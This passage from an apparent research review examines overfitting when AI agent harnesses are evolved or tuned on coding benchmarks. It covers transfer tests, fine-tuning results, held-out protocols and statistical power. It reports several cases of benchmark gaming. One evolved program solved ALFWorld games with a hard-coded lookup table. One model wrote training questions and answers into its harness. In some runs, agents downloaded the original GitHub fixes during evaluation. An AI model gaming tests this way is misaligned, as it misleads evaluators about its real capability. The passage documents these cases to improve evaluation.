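| Held-out tasks | Number | Original harness | Gain with AHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, three models | 34 | 63.2% | 0.0 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 450 | 51.6% | 3.1 points |
| SWE-rebench, March 2026 | 108 | 34.0% | 0.0 points |
| SWE-rebench, July 2026 | 107 | 27.4% | −1.2 points |
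| SWE-rebench, March 2026, small commercial model | 108 | 28.7% | 1.2 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2, small commercial model | 89 | 37.1% | 0.4 points |

The last two rows are VERSE's averages over three searches. None of the six gains is clearly above zero. The studies did not use identical versions of AHE, and in the VERSE experiments it sometimes went a whole round without producing a usable edit. Even so, AHE adds little on new coding tasks across these results, which makes the *Rethinking* study's finding of little or no gain more credible than its 34 test tasks alone would.

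The larger held-out gains come from methods that place more checks on the edits. HarnessCompass bans task-specific changes, and VERSE lets the optimizer test a draft before submitting it. HarnessCompass beat AHE by 5.7 points on Verified with the same model, tasks and starting harness, so the ban and its other changes are the most plausible reason for the lead. The evidence for VERSE's testing tools is less consistent. They improved three of the four optimizers on the Python test, but Meta-Harness lost 4.6 points when it had the tools without the ability to rewrite itself. Its optimizer tested drafts only on tasks that were already failing, so it could not detect when an edit broke something that worked.

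Gains also depend on the benchmark. With the small commercial model, VERSE gained 4.1 points on SWE-rebench and 3.5 on Terminal-Bench, while the four optimizers alone stayed within a point of the original harness on Terminal-Bench. If a shell is enough for most of Terminal-Bench's solvable tasks, a better harness has little to add. Fixing a bug in a large repository involves more searching, editing and testing, all of which tools can make easier. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the large gains on SWE-bench also started from very simple harnesses, which leave more basic improvements to find.

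The held-out tasks also differ in whether their repositories were used for tuning. HarnessCompass was tested on the same 12 repositories it had evolved on, and its rule against naming functions still allows changes that specifically suit Django, which supplies 231 of the 500 tasks. VERSE's March tasks come from repositories that its search never used, so its smaller average gain of 3.1 points is better evidence about new Python projects.

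## Experiments that move a tuned agent to another benchmark

A random split cannot reveal that a harness fits a quirk of the whole benchmark, because the quirk appears in both parts of the split, as the LiveMath answer option showed. Detecting the fit requires tasks without the quirk, and the simplest way to get them is to take a different benchmark and run the harness on it unchanged.

Ding and colleagues report a more extreme case from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. For one small model, Meta-Harness evolved a 503-line program that solved all 50 games used in the search without calling the model. The program contains a table of where 47 kinds of object usually are, patterns that match the wording of the instructions, and fixed recipes such as using the fridge to cool something. Ding and colleagues had kept several task types and scenarios out of the search, but the evolved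 harnesses were nearly perfect on those held-out games too. They suspect that the model rewriting the harnesses already contained knowledge of the benchmark. The program would probably fail in a household simulator with different wording.

To measure how much the two sides of a random split differ, Xia and colleagues labelled each task in DeepSWE, the benchmark of 113 original tasks, by what the software is for. They then calculated what share of tasks would need a different label for the two sides to have the same mix. This share averages 13% for random splits of DeepSWE, compared with 70% between DeepSWE and a set of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. In the Pro set, 59% of tasks concern features of finished products, while 67% of the DeepSWE tasks concern tools and libraries for programmers. The two benchmarks have no repositories in common. They still share some characteristics, such as hidden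 tests, so a harness could fit both and fail elsewhere.

### From SWE-bench Pro to DeepSWE

Xia and colleagues used those 100 Pro tasks to develop TransHarness, a method that adds rules to an existing harness. They chose mainly hard tasks, 78 of which no model had solved in the public records. The method has five steps:

1. Run the starting harness three times on each task.
2. Where one attempt succeeded and another failed, have a model compare them and write a rule. Each rule has a trigger, such as a passing test, and advice for the agent at that point.
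3. Replay the trigger on recorded runs of other tasks. Discard rules that fire in nearly every run or that single out successful runs more often than failed ones.
4. Have another model discard rules that depend on the original task's solution, or that demand a correction without evidence from the task at hand.
5. Freeze the harness and run it on DeepSWE v1.1 and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

The main comparison on DeepSWE includes three other evolution methods, which were given the same Pro tasks, starting harness (mini-SWE-agent) and model (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Each resulting harness was run three times on each of the 113 tasks, for 339 runs per harness. The two middle columns give the percentage of all runs in which the new harness succeeded where the original had failed, and the percentage in which it failed where the original had succeeded.

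| Harness | Score | Failures recovered | Successes lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.2% | – | – | – |
| Meta-Harness | 69.0% | 12.7% | 16.8% | −4.1 points |
| Self-Harness | 73.5% | 13.3% | 13.0% | +0.3 points |
| RRSI | 73.5% | 11.5% | 11.2% | +0.3 points |
| TransHarness | 76.4% | 13.0% | 9.7% | +3.2 points |

Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the tuning tasks and lost 4.1 on DeepSWE. These results are weak evidence of the benchmark overfitting that Xia and colleagues report. Their reproduction tried one candidate harness, while the original Terminal-Bench search tried ten. They tested that candidate twice on each tuning task, so the 2.0-point gain is about four more successes in 200 runs and may have been luck. The loss on DeepSWE is 14 fewer successes in 339 runs, with a standard error of roughly three points.

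Another reproduction found a small gain. In *ModularRSI*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran Meta-Harness on tasks they had collected separately from any benchmark, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 47.6% to 49.4%. That is only five more successes in 267 runs, and each reproduction tested the harness from a single search, so neither shows much about Meta-Harness in general.

The gain for TransHarness is also uncertain. It solved 259 of the 339 runs, compared with 248 for the original harness. The gains in the three rounds were 6.2, 3.5 and 0.0 percentage points. The 95% interval for the overall gain runs from −2.4 to 8.8 points, so this comparison alone cannot establish that the rules helped.

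Xia and colleagues also tested the method with two other models and with three more elaborate harnesses. The score rose in all twelve comparisons across both benchmarks, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. Twelve rises out of twelve would be very unlikely if the rules had no effect, so this is better evidence than any single interval. As with HarnessCompass, though, researchers could still have adjusted the method itself after seeing earlier results, even with the harness frozen.

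### Failures recovered minus successes lost

The table suggests that the methods differ mainly in how much they break. A short derivation shows why this matters more for strong agents. Let p be the share of runs that the original harness solves, r the share of its failures that the new harness recovers, and q the share of its successes that the new harness loses. The new harness solves p(1 − q) + (1 − p)r of the runs. Subtracting p gives

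net gain = (1 − p)r − pq.

In the TransHarness experiment, the original harness succeeded on 248 runs and failed on 91. The new harness succeeded on 44 of the 91 failed runs, so r is 48.4%, and failed on 33 of the 248 successful ones, so q is 13.3%. The recoveries add 13.0 points to the success rate (26.8% × 48.4%) and the losses subtract 9.7 (73.2% × 13.3%). The net gain is 3.2 points when calculated before rounding.

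The gain is positive only if q, the share of successes lost, is less than r(1 − p)/p, where r is the share of failures recovered and p is the original success rate. With r at 48.4%, this limit is 17.7%. Meta-Harness recovered almost the same share of failures, 47%, but lost 23% of the successes, so its score fell.

As p rises, there are fewer failures to recover and more successes at risk. The next table applies the same r and q to agents of different strength.

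| Original score | Failures recovered | Successes lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38.7 points | 2.7 points | +36.0 points |
| 50% | 24.2 points | 6.7 points | +17.5 points |
| 73.2% | 13.0 points | 9.7 points | +3.2 points |
| 90% | 4.8 points | 12.0 points | −7.1 points |

With these rates, the new harness would lower the score of any agent that already solves more than about 78% of the tasks. In practice, the rates would not stay fixed. Some of the 44 recoveries and 33 losses are run-to-run luck and would occur even with an unchanged harness, and a strong agent's successes may be harder to disrupt. Strong agents can also improve. In DeepSeek's own harness, TransHarness raised the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 89.9% to 95.5%, more than half of the possible 10.1 points, although the interval again includes zero (−1.1 to 12.4).

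This arithmetic helps explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points when it started from a very simple agent, while reported gains from searches that start with mature harnesses are a few points at most. It also means that a harness developed with a weak model may reduce a stronger model's performance, even if the developer tuned it on suitable tasks.

The timing and wording of a rule affect how many successes it breaks. When Xia and colleagues gave the same advice at the first opportunity instead of waiting for the trigger, the harness recovered almost as many failures (12.7%) but lost more successes (13.3%), and scored 72.6%. When they replaced the advice with a fixed correction, the score fell to 65.5%. One draft rule required the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A reviewing model narrowed it to failures caused by the current change, because a good solution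 could leave an unrelated failure alone.

Evolving a harness often makes an agent fail tasks it could solve before. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, evolved sixteen agents with four methods, two starting harnesses and two benchmarks, and ran each one eight times per task. Every agent solved some tasks that its starting version never had, and never solved others that the starting version had solved at least once. One agent's average score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose by 2.7 points, but the number of tasks it solved at least once fell by three. Luck accounts for some of these gains and losses, because two sets of eight runs with an unchanged agent would also differ on a few tasks.

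Wang and colleagues then ran the same agents, unchanged, on other benchmarks. The share of general tasks solved at least once usually fell. For coding tasks, that share rose for agents based on OpenAI's Codex, in which the search could change only outer layers such as prompts, skills and configuration.

### How many tuning tasks are enough

Xia and colleagues also constructed harnesses from smaller parts of their tuning set. This result bears directly on development splits, which are often small.

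| Tuning tasks | DeepSWE score | Failures recovered | Successes lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69.9% | 12.1% | 15.3% | −3.2 points |
| 50 | 70.8% | 14.7% | 17.1% | −2.4 points |
| 75 | 74.3% | 14.2% | 13.0% | +1.2 points |
| 100 | 76.4% | 13.0% | 9.7% | +3.2 points |

The harnesses tuned on 25 and 50 tasks scored below the starting harness. They solved about as many of the tasks it had failed as the other tuned harnesses did, but they failed more of the tasks it had solved. One likely reason is that a rule drawn from a few tasks often depends on circumstances specific to those tasks, and a set of 25 contains few counterexamples that would show the developer this.

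For comparison, SWE-agent's sweep used 37 tasks, and the development set of SWE-bench Lite has 23. But choosing between two file-viewer sizes is less likely to cause overfitting than writing new rules, because neither setting refers to anything in the tasks.

The table does not establish a minimum number of tasks, because each row is one harness and every change in the last column falls within an uncertainty of about six points either way, as in the main comparison. Xia and colleagues constructed the first three harnesses by a somewhat different procedure from the fourth, so the change in score from 75 to 100 tasks may partly reflect that difference. Among the first three, the score rises by 4.4 points, or 15 runs.

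A small tuning set may be enough to add missing basics to a simple harness but too small to improve a good one. HarnessCompass, for example, used 50 tasks to improve a bare shell.

### Gains that carried over

ModularRSI gives a clearer positive result. Wu and colleagues had annotators write 2,000 new tasks from public material, guided by the two target benchmarks' categories but not their tasks. The researchers evolved one harness on 120 terminal tasks and another on 120 repository tasks, and tested both on both benchmarks. The scores are averages over three runs.

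| Harness evolved on | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 73.4% | 47.6% |
| Terminal tasks | 75.8% | 52.4% |
| Repository tasks | 76.4% | 49.4% |

Both harnesses improved on both benchmarks, and each gained more on the benchmark that resembled its tuning tasks. On Verified, tuning on terminal tasks raised the score by 2.4 points, compared with 3.0 for tuning on repository tasks. Each score comes from 1,500 runs, so run-to-run luck is an unlikely explanation for the 2.4-point rise. On Terminal-Bench, tuning on repository tasks raised the score by only 1.9 points, a difference of five runs, compared with 4.9 points for tuning on terminal tasks. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' *Rethinking* study found no gain even on held-out tasks from the tuning benchmark, so the method and the tuning tasks probably matter more than how similar the benchmarks are.

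*DarwinX* (2026) reports a larger difference in the same direction. A harness evolved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 solved 421 of the 500 Verified tasks (84.2%) with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 80.8% for a reference configuration. The search had added seven skills, all for verifying work or checking that output files meet the task's requirements, and such skills should help with most software tasks. However, the search may not have started from the reference configuration, so the 3.4-point difference may not measure the gain from evolution.

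### Fine-tuning the model on SWE-bench-style tasks

Developers can also fit the model itself to a benchmark family, by fine-tuning it (training it further) on recordings of agents that resolve GitHub issues. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested whether seven such models had become better at other coding tasks. Three of the four tests use Django, the largest source of Verified tasks, so general skill gained from fine-tuning should have been easy to see:

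- **Generation:** write a missing method from its description and the rest of the file.
- **Completion:** write the second half of a method.
- **Repair:** find and fix a broken method, given the file and the error report.
- **LiveCodeBench:** solve programming-contest problems.

The Django tests have 359 methods each, and Django's own test suite checks the answers. The models had to answer in a single reply, without a harness. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost compared with the model it started from.

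| Fine-tuned model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
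| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model improved greatly on Verified, but 18 of the 28 other results were worse than before. Shibaev and colleagues conclude that the training taught a specific task rather than coding in general. Most of the losses were in completion and repair. Six of the seven models improved slightly in generation, which might be a small general benefit, but most of these changes could be due to chance.

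Formatting problems explain only about half of the cases in which a fine-tuned model failed a Django task that its base model had solved. Unreadable output or faulty indentation caused 47.2% of these failures, and errors in the code itself caused the other 52.8%. The test setting may have contributed to the formatting problems, because the fine-tuned models had learned to work in many small steps with tools and the test required one reply in a fixed format. SWE-agent-LM-7B, for instance, often wrapped its code in tags that the grading program could not interpret.

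Shibaev and colleagues checked the objection by running the generation test inside the SWE-agent harness, where the model has to open the file itself.

| Model | Single reply | SWE-agent, 10 steps | SWE-agent, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (base) | 52.9% | 0.0% | – |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (base) | 64.1% | 8.6% | – |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% | 63.5% |

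The fine-tuned models did far better than their base models inside the harness. With 75 steps, the larger fine-tuned model nearly matched its single-reply score. Shibaev and colleagues take this as further evidence against general improvement, because the harness gave no advantage over a single reply. But they did not give the base model 75 steps, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning still helps with that many steps.

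The base models' low scores also suggest that fine-tuning mostly taught the models to operate an agent's tools. The smaller base model can write more than half of these methods when it is given the file, but none when it has to use the tools and is limited to ten steps. Much of the gain on Verified may therefore come from learning tool use, which is useful for agents but is not the same as writing better code.

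Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on each Django task separately. Scores always rose on the trained task but fell in 13 of 18 comparisons on other tasks. Both experiments used narrowly trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about frontier models, which are trained on many kinds of task.

### Tuning on five benchmarks at once

Tuning on several benchmarks might avoid a narrow fit to one. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, tuned a harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-bench Pro, and benchmarks of phone apps, financial documents and bank customer service. The initial harness had 49 lines. In each of five rounds, the model attempted 12 new tasks from each benchmark and then rewrote the harness it was running on. The system accepted any new version that ran, without using a validation set to choose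 between versions.

The first comparison uses held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks.

| Model | Original harness | Evolved harness | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, three searches | 55.7% | 60.6% | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

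GPT-5.6 Luna damaged its own harness by making it delete older messages to keep conversations short. The deleted messages sometimes included the user's request, and runs became longer as a result. The model wrongly treated the longer runs as useless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000.

Xu then tested one of the GPT-5.6 Sol harnesses on five other benchmarks, where it gained 12.5 points on average. Almost all of this came from BrowseComp-Plus, which tests research in a large collection of web pages, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The original harness passed the full output of every command to the model, and on 65 of the 100 tasks a search printed more text than the model could accept, which ended the run. The evolved harness truncates long output. OpenAI's Codex already did this, and it scored 93%. On the other four benchmarks, the average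 gain was 1.6 points, and the interval includes zero. The largest of these gains, 5.7 points on DeepSWE, amounts to three of 53 tasks.

A gain that fails to transfer to another benchmark isn't always a sign of overfitting. The tuned harness scored ten points higher than the original on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Pro, but both scored 78% on SWE-bench Verified. Excessive output had ended 12% of the original harness's runs on Pro but only 1% on Verified, so even a sound fix for that problem could do little to raise the Verified score.

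Mixing benchmarks did not prevent narrow rules either. Xu later continued the search on a sixth benchmark and included some old tasks to protect earlier gains. The last edit ended every task as soon as the agent sent the user a message. One category of tasks on the phone-app benchmark requires more work after the first message, and the number solved fell from eight of 20 to zero. None of the old tasks in that round belonged to this category.

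Early trials on the phone-app benchmark alone also suggest that the number of task runs per round matters. With 12 runs per round, the harness scored 55% on training tasks and 47% on held-out tasks, and the model had written training questions and their answers into the code. With 24 runs per round and the same total number of runs, it scored 48% on training tasks and 54% on held-out tasks. Each result comes from one search. Xu did not test any harness evolved on a single benchmark against the five outside benchmarks, so it is unknown whether mixing benchmarks improved transfer.

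## Held-out evaluation in practice

### A protocol for 500 tasks

A held-out test works only if the team decides which tasks to hold out before it starts tuning. Suppose a team has collected 500 tasks, 20 from each of 25 repositories, and wants to know whether its new harness beats its old one when both use the same model. It could divide the tasks like this.

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Use |
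|---|---|---|---|
| Development split | 100 | 5 | Reading everything and tuning freely |
| Validation set | 100 | 5 others | Choosing among finished candidates |
| Test split | 300 | 15 others, with only fixes newer than the model | One final comparison |

Dividing the tasks by repository keeps a tip about running one project's tests from raising the test score. Dividing them by date keeps out fixes that the model saw in training. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark for code review, similarly recommends using only pull requests merged after each model's training cut-off. Neither division removes flaws that all 500 tasks share, such as the giveaway answer option in LiveMath. The collection also has to be balanced across repositories. If the team used SWE-bench Verified, any set that received Django would consist mostly of Django tasks.

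During design, the team reads logs, hidden tests and gold patches only for the 100 development tasks. This keeps knowledge of particular test tasks out of the prompts and tools. The development score is still inflated, because the team fitted the harness to those tasks. Information from test tasks can also reach the design indirectly. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) documents attempts to improve a small coding agent for a contest. One repair was based partly on a scan of the agent's commands in 1,024 earlier runs, all on tasks later used to test the repaired version. The scan ignored whether the agent had solved the tasks, and Nguyen disclosed the scan before the test.

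Once the team has a few finished candidates, it runs them on the validation tasks and keeps the best. This avoids picking a version just because it fits the development tasks most closely. The winner's validation score still contains selection bias, and 100 tasks are too few to choose reliably between similar candidates. Nguyen did this three times, each time running the variants and the original agent twice on 48 tasks, then comparing the best-scoring variant with the original on new tasks.

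| What the variants changed | Variants | Lead on the 48 selection tasks | New tasks | Lead on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the prompt | 5 | 6.2 points | 72 | −0.35 points |
| File editing | 2 | 1.0 points | 128 | −0.39 points |
| An added sub-agent | 2 | 5.2 points | 128 | 4.10 points |

If the first five variants had been exactly as good as the original, the best of them would still have led by 2.4 points on average. Nguyen estimates that ranking such variants would take about 830 runs of each, compared with the 96 in these trials.

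The team then freezes the harness, the model version and all limits, and writes down what result will count as an improvement so that it can't adjust the criterion to suit the outcome. In Nguyen's simulations, a change with no effect passed the planned test less than 2% of the time. When the developer could drop the worst tasks after seeing the results, such a change passed 32% to 41% of the time. Freezing does not help if the provider hosting the model updates it.

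Next, the team runs both harnesses on the 300 test tasks and compares them once. It can run each task several times if it fixes the number in advance, so that it can't report the best of several test scores. The agents should have no internet access, because the fixes are public. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) report that in early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the original fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs.

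Chance can still decide a single comparison, in either direction. Nguyen's third candidate gained more than the 3.45 points the plan required, but it failed because its p-value of 0.04 was above the plan's limit of 0.025. The change may still have helped, since by the plan's estimate a test of this size would detect a true gain of 3.45 points only about half the time.

The comparison also uses up the test tasks, because if the team changes the harness in response to the result, it cannot use the same 300 tasks for a second unbiased test. Nguyen tested the second and third candidates on the same 128 tasks, and designed the third after seeing how the second had done. By the end, only 100 of the 579 usable tasks were unused, and 68 of those came from one repository.

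Finally, the team runs both frozen harnesses on a benchmark from another source. This can reveal that the new harness is fitted to the way the team built its own tasks. The team should name the benchmark in advance so that it can't try several and report only the most favourable one. The result still doesn't show how the harness would do on a third benchmark. If the new harness shows no gain, it may be overfitted to the team's tasks, or the benchmark may rarely have the problem it fixes. For example, the harness that fixed overlong output on SWE-bench Pro had almost none to fix on Verified.

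### The cost in precision

Holding out 200 tasks for design leaves fewer for the final comparison, which makes the measured gain less precise. Each task scores +1 if only the new harness solves it, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise, and the measured gain is the average score. If the harnesses disagree on a share D of the tasks and the true gain is g, the variance of the measured gain over n independent tasks is (D − g²)/n.

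A two-sided test at the 5% level detects the gain with 80% probability if the gain is 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (D − g²) / g².

If the harnesses disagree on 20% of tasks and the true gain is 3 points, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0009) / 0.0009, or about 1,740 tasks. The new harness alone would solve about 200 of these, and the old one alone about 148. The table uses the same formula for smaller test splits.

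| Test tasks | 95% interval for one score near 50% | Smallest gain detected with 80% probability | Chance of detecting a 3-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 12.1 points | 10% |
| 300 | ±5.7 points | 7.1 points | 21% |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 5.6 points | 32% |
| 1,740 | ±2.3 points | 3.0 points | 80% |

With 300 test tasks, the team can reliably detect gains of 7.1 points or more, compared with 5.6 points if it had used all 500. This loss of sensitivity is modest and worth accepting for an unbiased result. The larger problem is that even 500 tasks are too few to reliably detect the gains of two or three points that developers often report.

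Fewer tasks are enough if the two harnesses usually produce the same outcome on a task. When Liu and Han switched harnesses but kept the same DeepSeek model, 7% to 8% of the outcomes on 445 Verified tasks changed. If 8% of outcomes differ, detecting a 3-point gain takes about 690 tasks. A team can estimate this rate for its own harnesses from the validation tasks before choosing the test size.

The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks from the same repository tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the gains on any two tasks from the same repository have a correlation of just 0.05. With 20 tasks per repository, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large, so the 300 test tasks give about as much precision as 154 independent ones.

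Nguyen allows for this by treating whole repositories as the units when calculating the p-value. The plan also required a gain in at least three repositories and an overall gain that stayed positive when any one repository was left out. These conditions make gains limited to a few repositories hard to confirm. In simulations with 200 tasks from 20 repositories, the rule detected an evenly spread gain of 5.2 points about 90% of the time, but a gain confined to four repositories only 25% of the time.

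### Repeated runs, pooled benchmarks and cross-validation

Running each task several times removes some of the noise. In Liu and Han's experiments, rerunning an unchanged agent typically changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest Verified tasks. At that rate, 13 of the 20 points of disagreement in the example would come from run-to-run luck and 7 from lasting differences between the harnesses. Running each harness five times would cut the part due to luck from 13 points to 2.6, and the required number of tasks from 1,740 to about 830. Even with unlimited runs, about 600 tasks would be needed.

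Running the two harnesses five times each on 830 tasks takes 8,300 attempts, while running them once each on 1,740 tasks takes 3,480. Adding new tasks is therefore more efficient than repeating runs, if the team can get them. If it has only its 300 test tasks, running each harness five times lowers the smallest detectable gain from 7.1 to 4.9 points.

Repeated runs do not show whether a gain holds in other repositories. Nguyen's third candidate solved 118 of 512 attempts and the original agent solved 97. That lead is 2.9 standard deviations when only run-to-run noise is counted, so the two agents very probably differ on those 128 tasks. The evidence was too weak to pass when repositories were the units. Most of the tasks could give little information either way, since the original agent failed 83 in all eight of its runs and solved 10 every time.

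Pooling benchmarks adds tasks from new sources, but not many. SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro V2, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 together have 1,344 tasks, still short of 1,740. Verified and Pro would make up 85% of the pool, so the average could rise even if the harness got worse at command-line work. Reports of a pooled result should therefore include the result for each benchmark.

Pooling over models has the same limitation. Over four models, Liu and Han found an average difference of 0.2 points between two harnesses, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2). They did not average the comparisons with a third harness, OpenCode, because its results varied too much between models.

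In cross-validation, the team would divide the 25 repositories into five groups of 100 tasks. It would tune a harness on four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until every group had served as the test. Each of the 500 tasks would then have a held-out result. The procedure suits automatic harness evolution, which can start from scratch each time, but not human developers, who cannot forget the tasks they have already read. It also requires five searches, and the result describes the search method rather than a single harness. Any two searches share three quarters of their tuning tasks, so the usual formulas understate the result's uncertainty.

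### Matching the held-out tasks to the claim

Which tasks a team should hold out depends on what it wants to claim. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) proposed that the more general the claim, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the tuning tasks. They defined four levels of generality and checked 17 agent benchmarks against them. The coding examples in the table are illustrations.

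| Level | What to hold out | Coding example | Benchmarks with suitable held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed distribution | New samples of the same kind | New issues from the same repositories | 1 of 1 |
| One task, under changing conditions | Samples from a different distribution | Issues from other repositories or later years | 3 of 6 |
| A whole domain | Other tasks in the domain | Code review or migration, for an agent tuned on bug fixes | 1 of 8 |
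| Any domain | Other domains | Office work | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks passed, even though Kapoor and colleagues also gave credit for stated plans to add held-out tasks. They considered overfitting a more serious problem for agents than contamination, because a developer can write knowledge of the test tasks directly into an agent's code.

"AI Agents That Matter" uses STeP as its main example. STeP led the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of six websites, with a score of 35.8%, over ten points more than the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for WebArena's tasks, such as opening a user's profile by adding `/user/` and a name to the site's address. That was reasonable for their purpose, which was to combine known procedures, but the profile procedure would fail if the site changed its addresses. The score is therefore a poor guide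 for choosing an agent for other websites.

Later benchmarks often provide only one kind of held-out task. The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) generates new cases from a private random seed for each of 41 types of engineering problem. OpenAI's Codex averaged 0.973 on the public cases and 0.995 on the new ones, and neither of the other two agents did worse on the new cases. This is good evidence that the public scores did not depend on remembered answers. But every new case belongs to one of the same 41 types, so the comparison cannot show how the agents would do on other types of problem.

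*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) covers more kinds of work, with tasks in programming, web development, office work and security. Its "hidden" code tests are hidden only from the agent while it works. The public release includes the full test suite, so developers can tune on it. SWE-bench Pro's private repositories and the 76 unpublished ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks offer better protection, and VERSE's tests on later issues in new repositories and languages come closest to the third row of the table. Even those tests only involve resolving issues, so they do not cover code review or other software work.

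### Private tests, submission limits and contests

A team that holds out its own tasks must enforce the holdout itself. If the benchmark's owner instead keeps the test tasks private and runs the agents, developers cannot read the tasks or tune on them one by one. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes the drawbacks of this arrangement. Outsiders cannot reproduce the scores. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the owner has to send the private tasks there and trust the developer not to keep them. Outsiders also cannot find faulty tasks, which is a serious drawback given that OpenAI's audit judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to be broken.

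Publishing half of the tasks is a compromise that lets outsiders inspect that half, and a much lower score on the private half is a sign of exposure or tuning. Sculley and colleagues go further and recommend treating a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over the internet. By that standard, a private test can be used only once on a closed model. They wrote the paper at Kaggle, which hosts the contests they recommend instead, but their own examples show that information about the test data can leak in contests too. In an earthquake-prediction contest, a few teams found a research paper with a graph and summary statistics of the test data.

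Owners can also limit how often developers submit. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) explains that without a limit, participants could work out the answers by trial and error, and that teams can get around a limit by coordinating or registering more than once. The contest that Nguyen entered allows one submission a day and shows a public score on 58 hidden tasks. Resubmitting the same files typically changes the score by about 1.5 tasks. If a team submitted the same agent daily for a month, its best score would exceed its average by about three tasks, or 5.5 points, through luck alone. The limit also slows honest comparisons. Nguyen calculates that detecting a gain of two tasks would take about ten submissions of each version, or twenty days.

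The K Prize goes further by collecting its test tasks after the entries are final. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, announced it with the help of SWE-bench's creators. In *Konwinski Prize* (2024), he offered a million dollars to the first open-source system to solve 90% of the tasks. The first round closed in March 2025 with entries from 616 teams, according to *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (2025). The organisers froze the entries for about three months, then ran them offline on GitHub issues collected from that period, so no entrant could have trained or tuned on those issues.

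The K Prize winner solved 7.5% of the tasks (Digital Watch, *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*) and received $50,000 (Brandom, 2025, *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*). In the same month, mini-SWE-agent scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified. The K Prize admitted only models with published weights and was aimed at smaller ones, and its issues lacked the human screening used for Verified, so the gap does not measure contamination. Running the winning entry on Verified would at least have shown how much of the gap remained with the same agent on both benchmarks.

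The contest format excludes the closed models that most leaderboards feature, and the result came more than four months after the deadline, when newer models were already available. It also gives each team only one unbiased result per round. A contest like this is useful as an occasional check on public leaderboards, but too slow to guide development.

### One harness for every model

Unlike these arrangements, SWE-bench's bash-only leaderboard separates the model's contribution from the harness's by running every model in mini-SWE-agent, at temperature 0 where the model allows it. The SWE-bench maintainers have a policy of not tuning this setup for higher scores, so they only make general fixes to the software and clarify the prompt. Each entry carries a version number.

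This policy prevents a model from ranking higher just because its developer spent more time on the harness, but the harness can still favor some models. mini-SWE-agent never shortens the conversation, so a model that works in many steps can fill its context window. With Qwen3.8-27B, this ended 11 of 45 attempts in one run on Liu and Han's hard tasks, though mostly on tasks that the model also failed in the other harnesses. The leaderboard also does not measure how well a model does in the product its users run.

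Liu and Han measured how much the choice of harness matters by comparing the effect of switching harnesses with the effect of rerunning the same harness. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. The table gives the resolve rates of the four models tested on the larger set of Verified tasks. Where there are two figures, the second is from a rerun.

| Model | Tasks | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
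|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 445 | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 445 | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 445 | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% | 66.6% |

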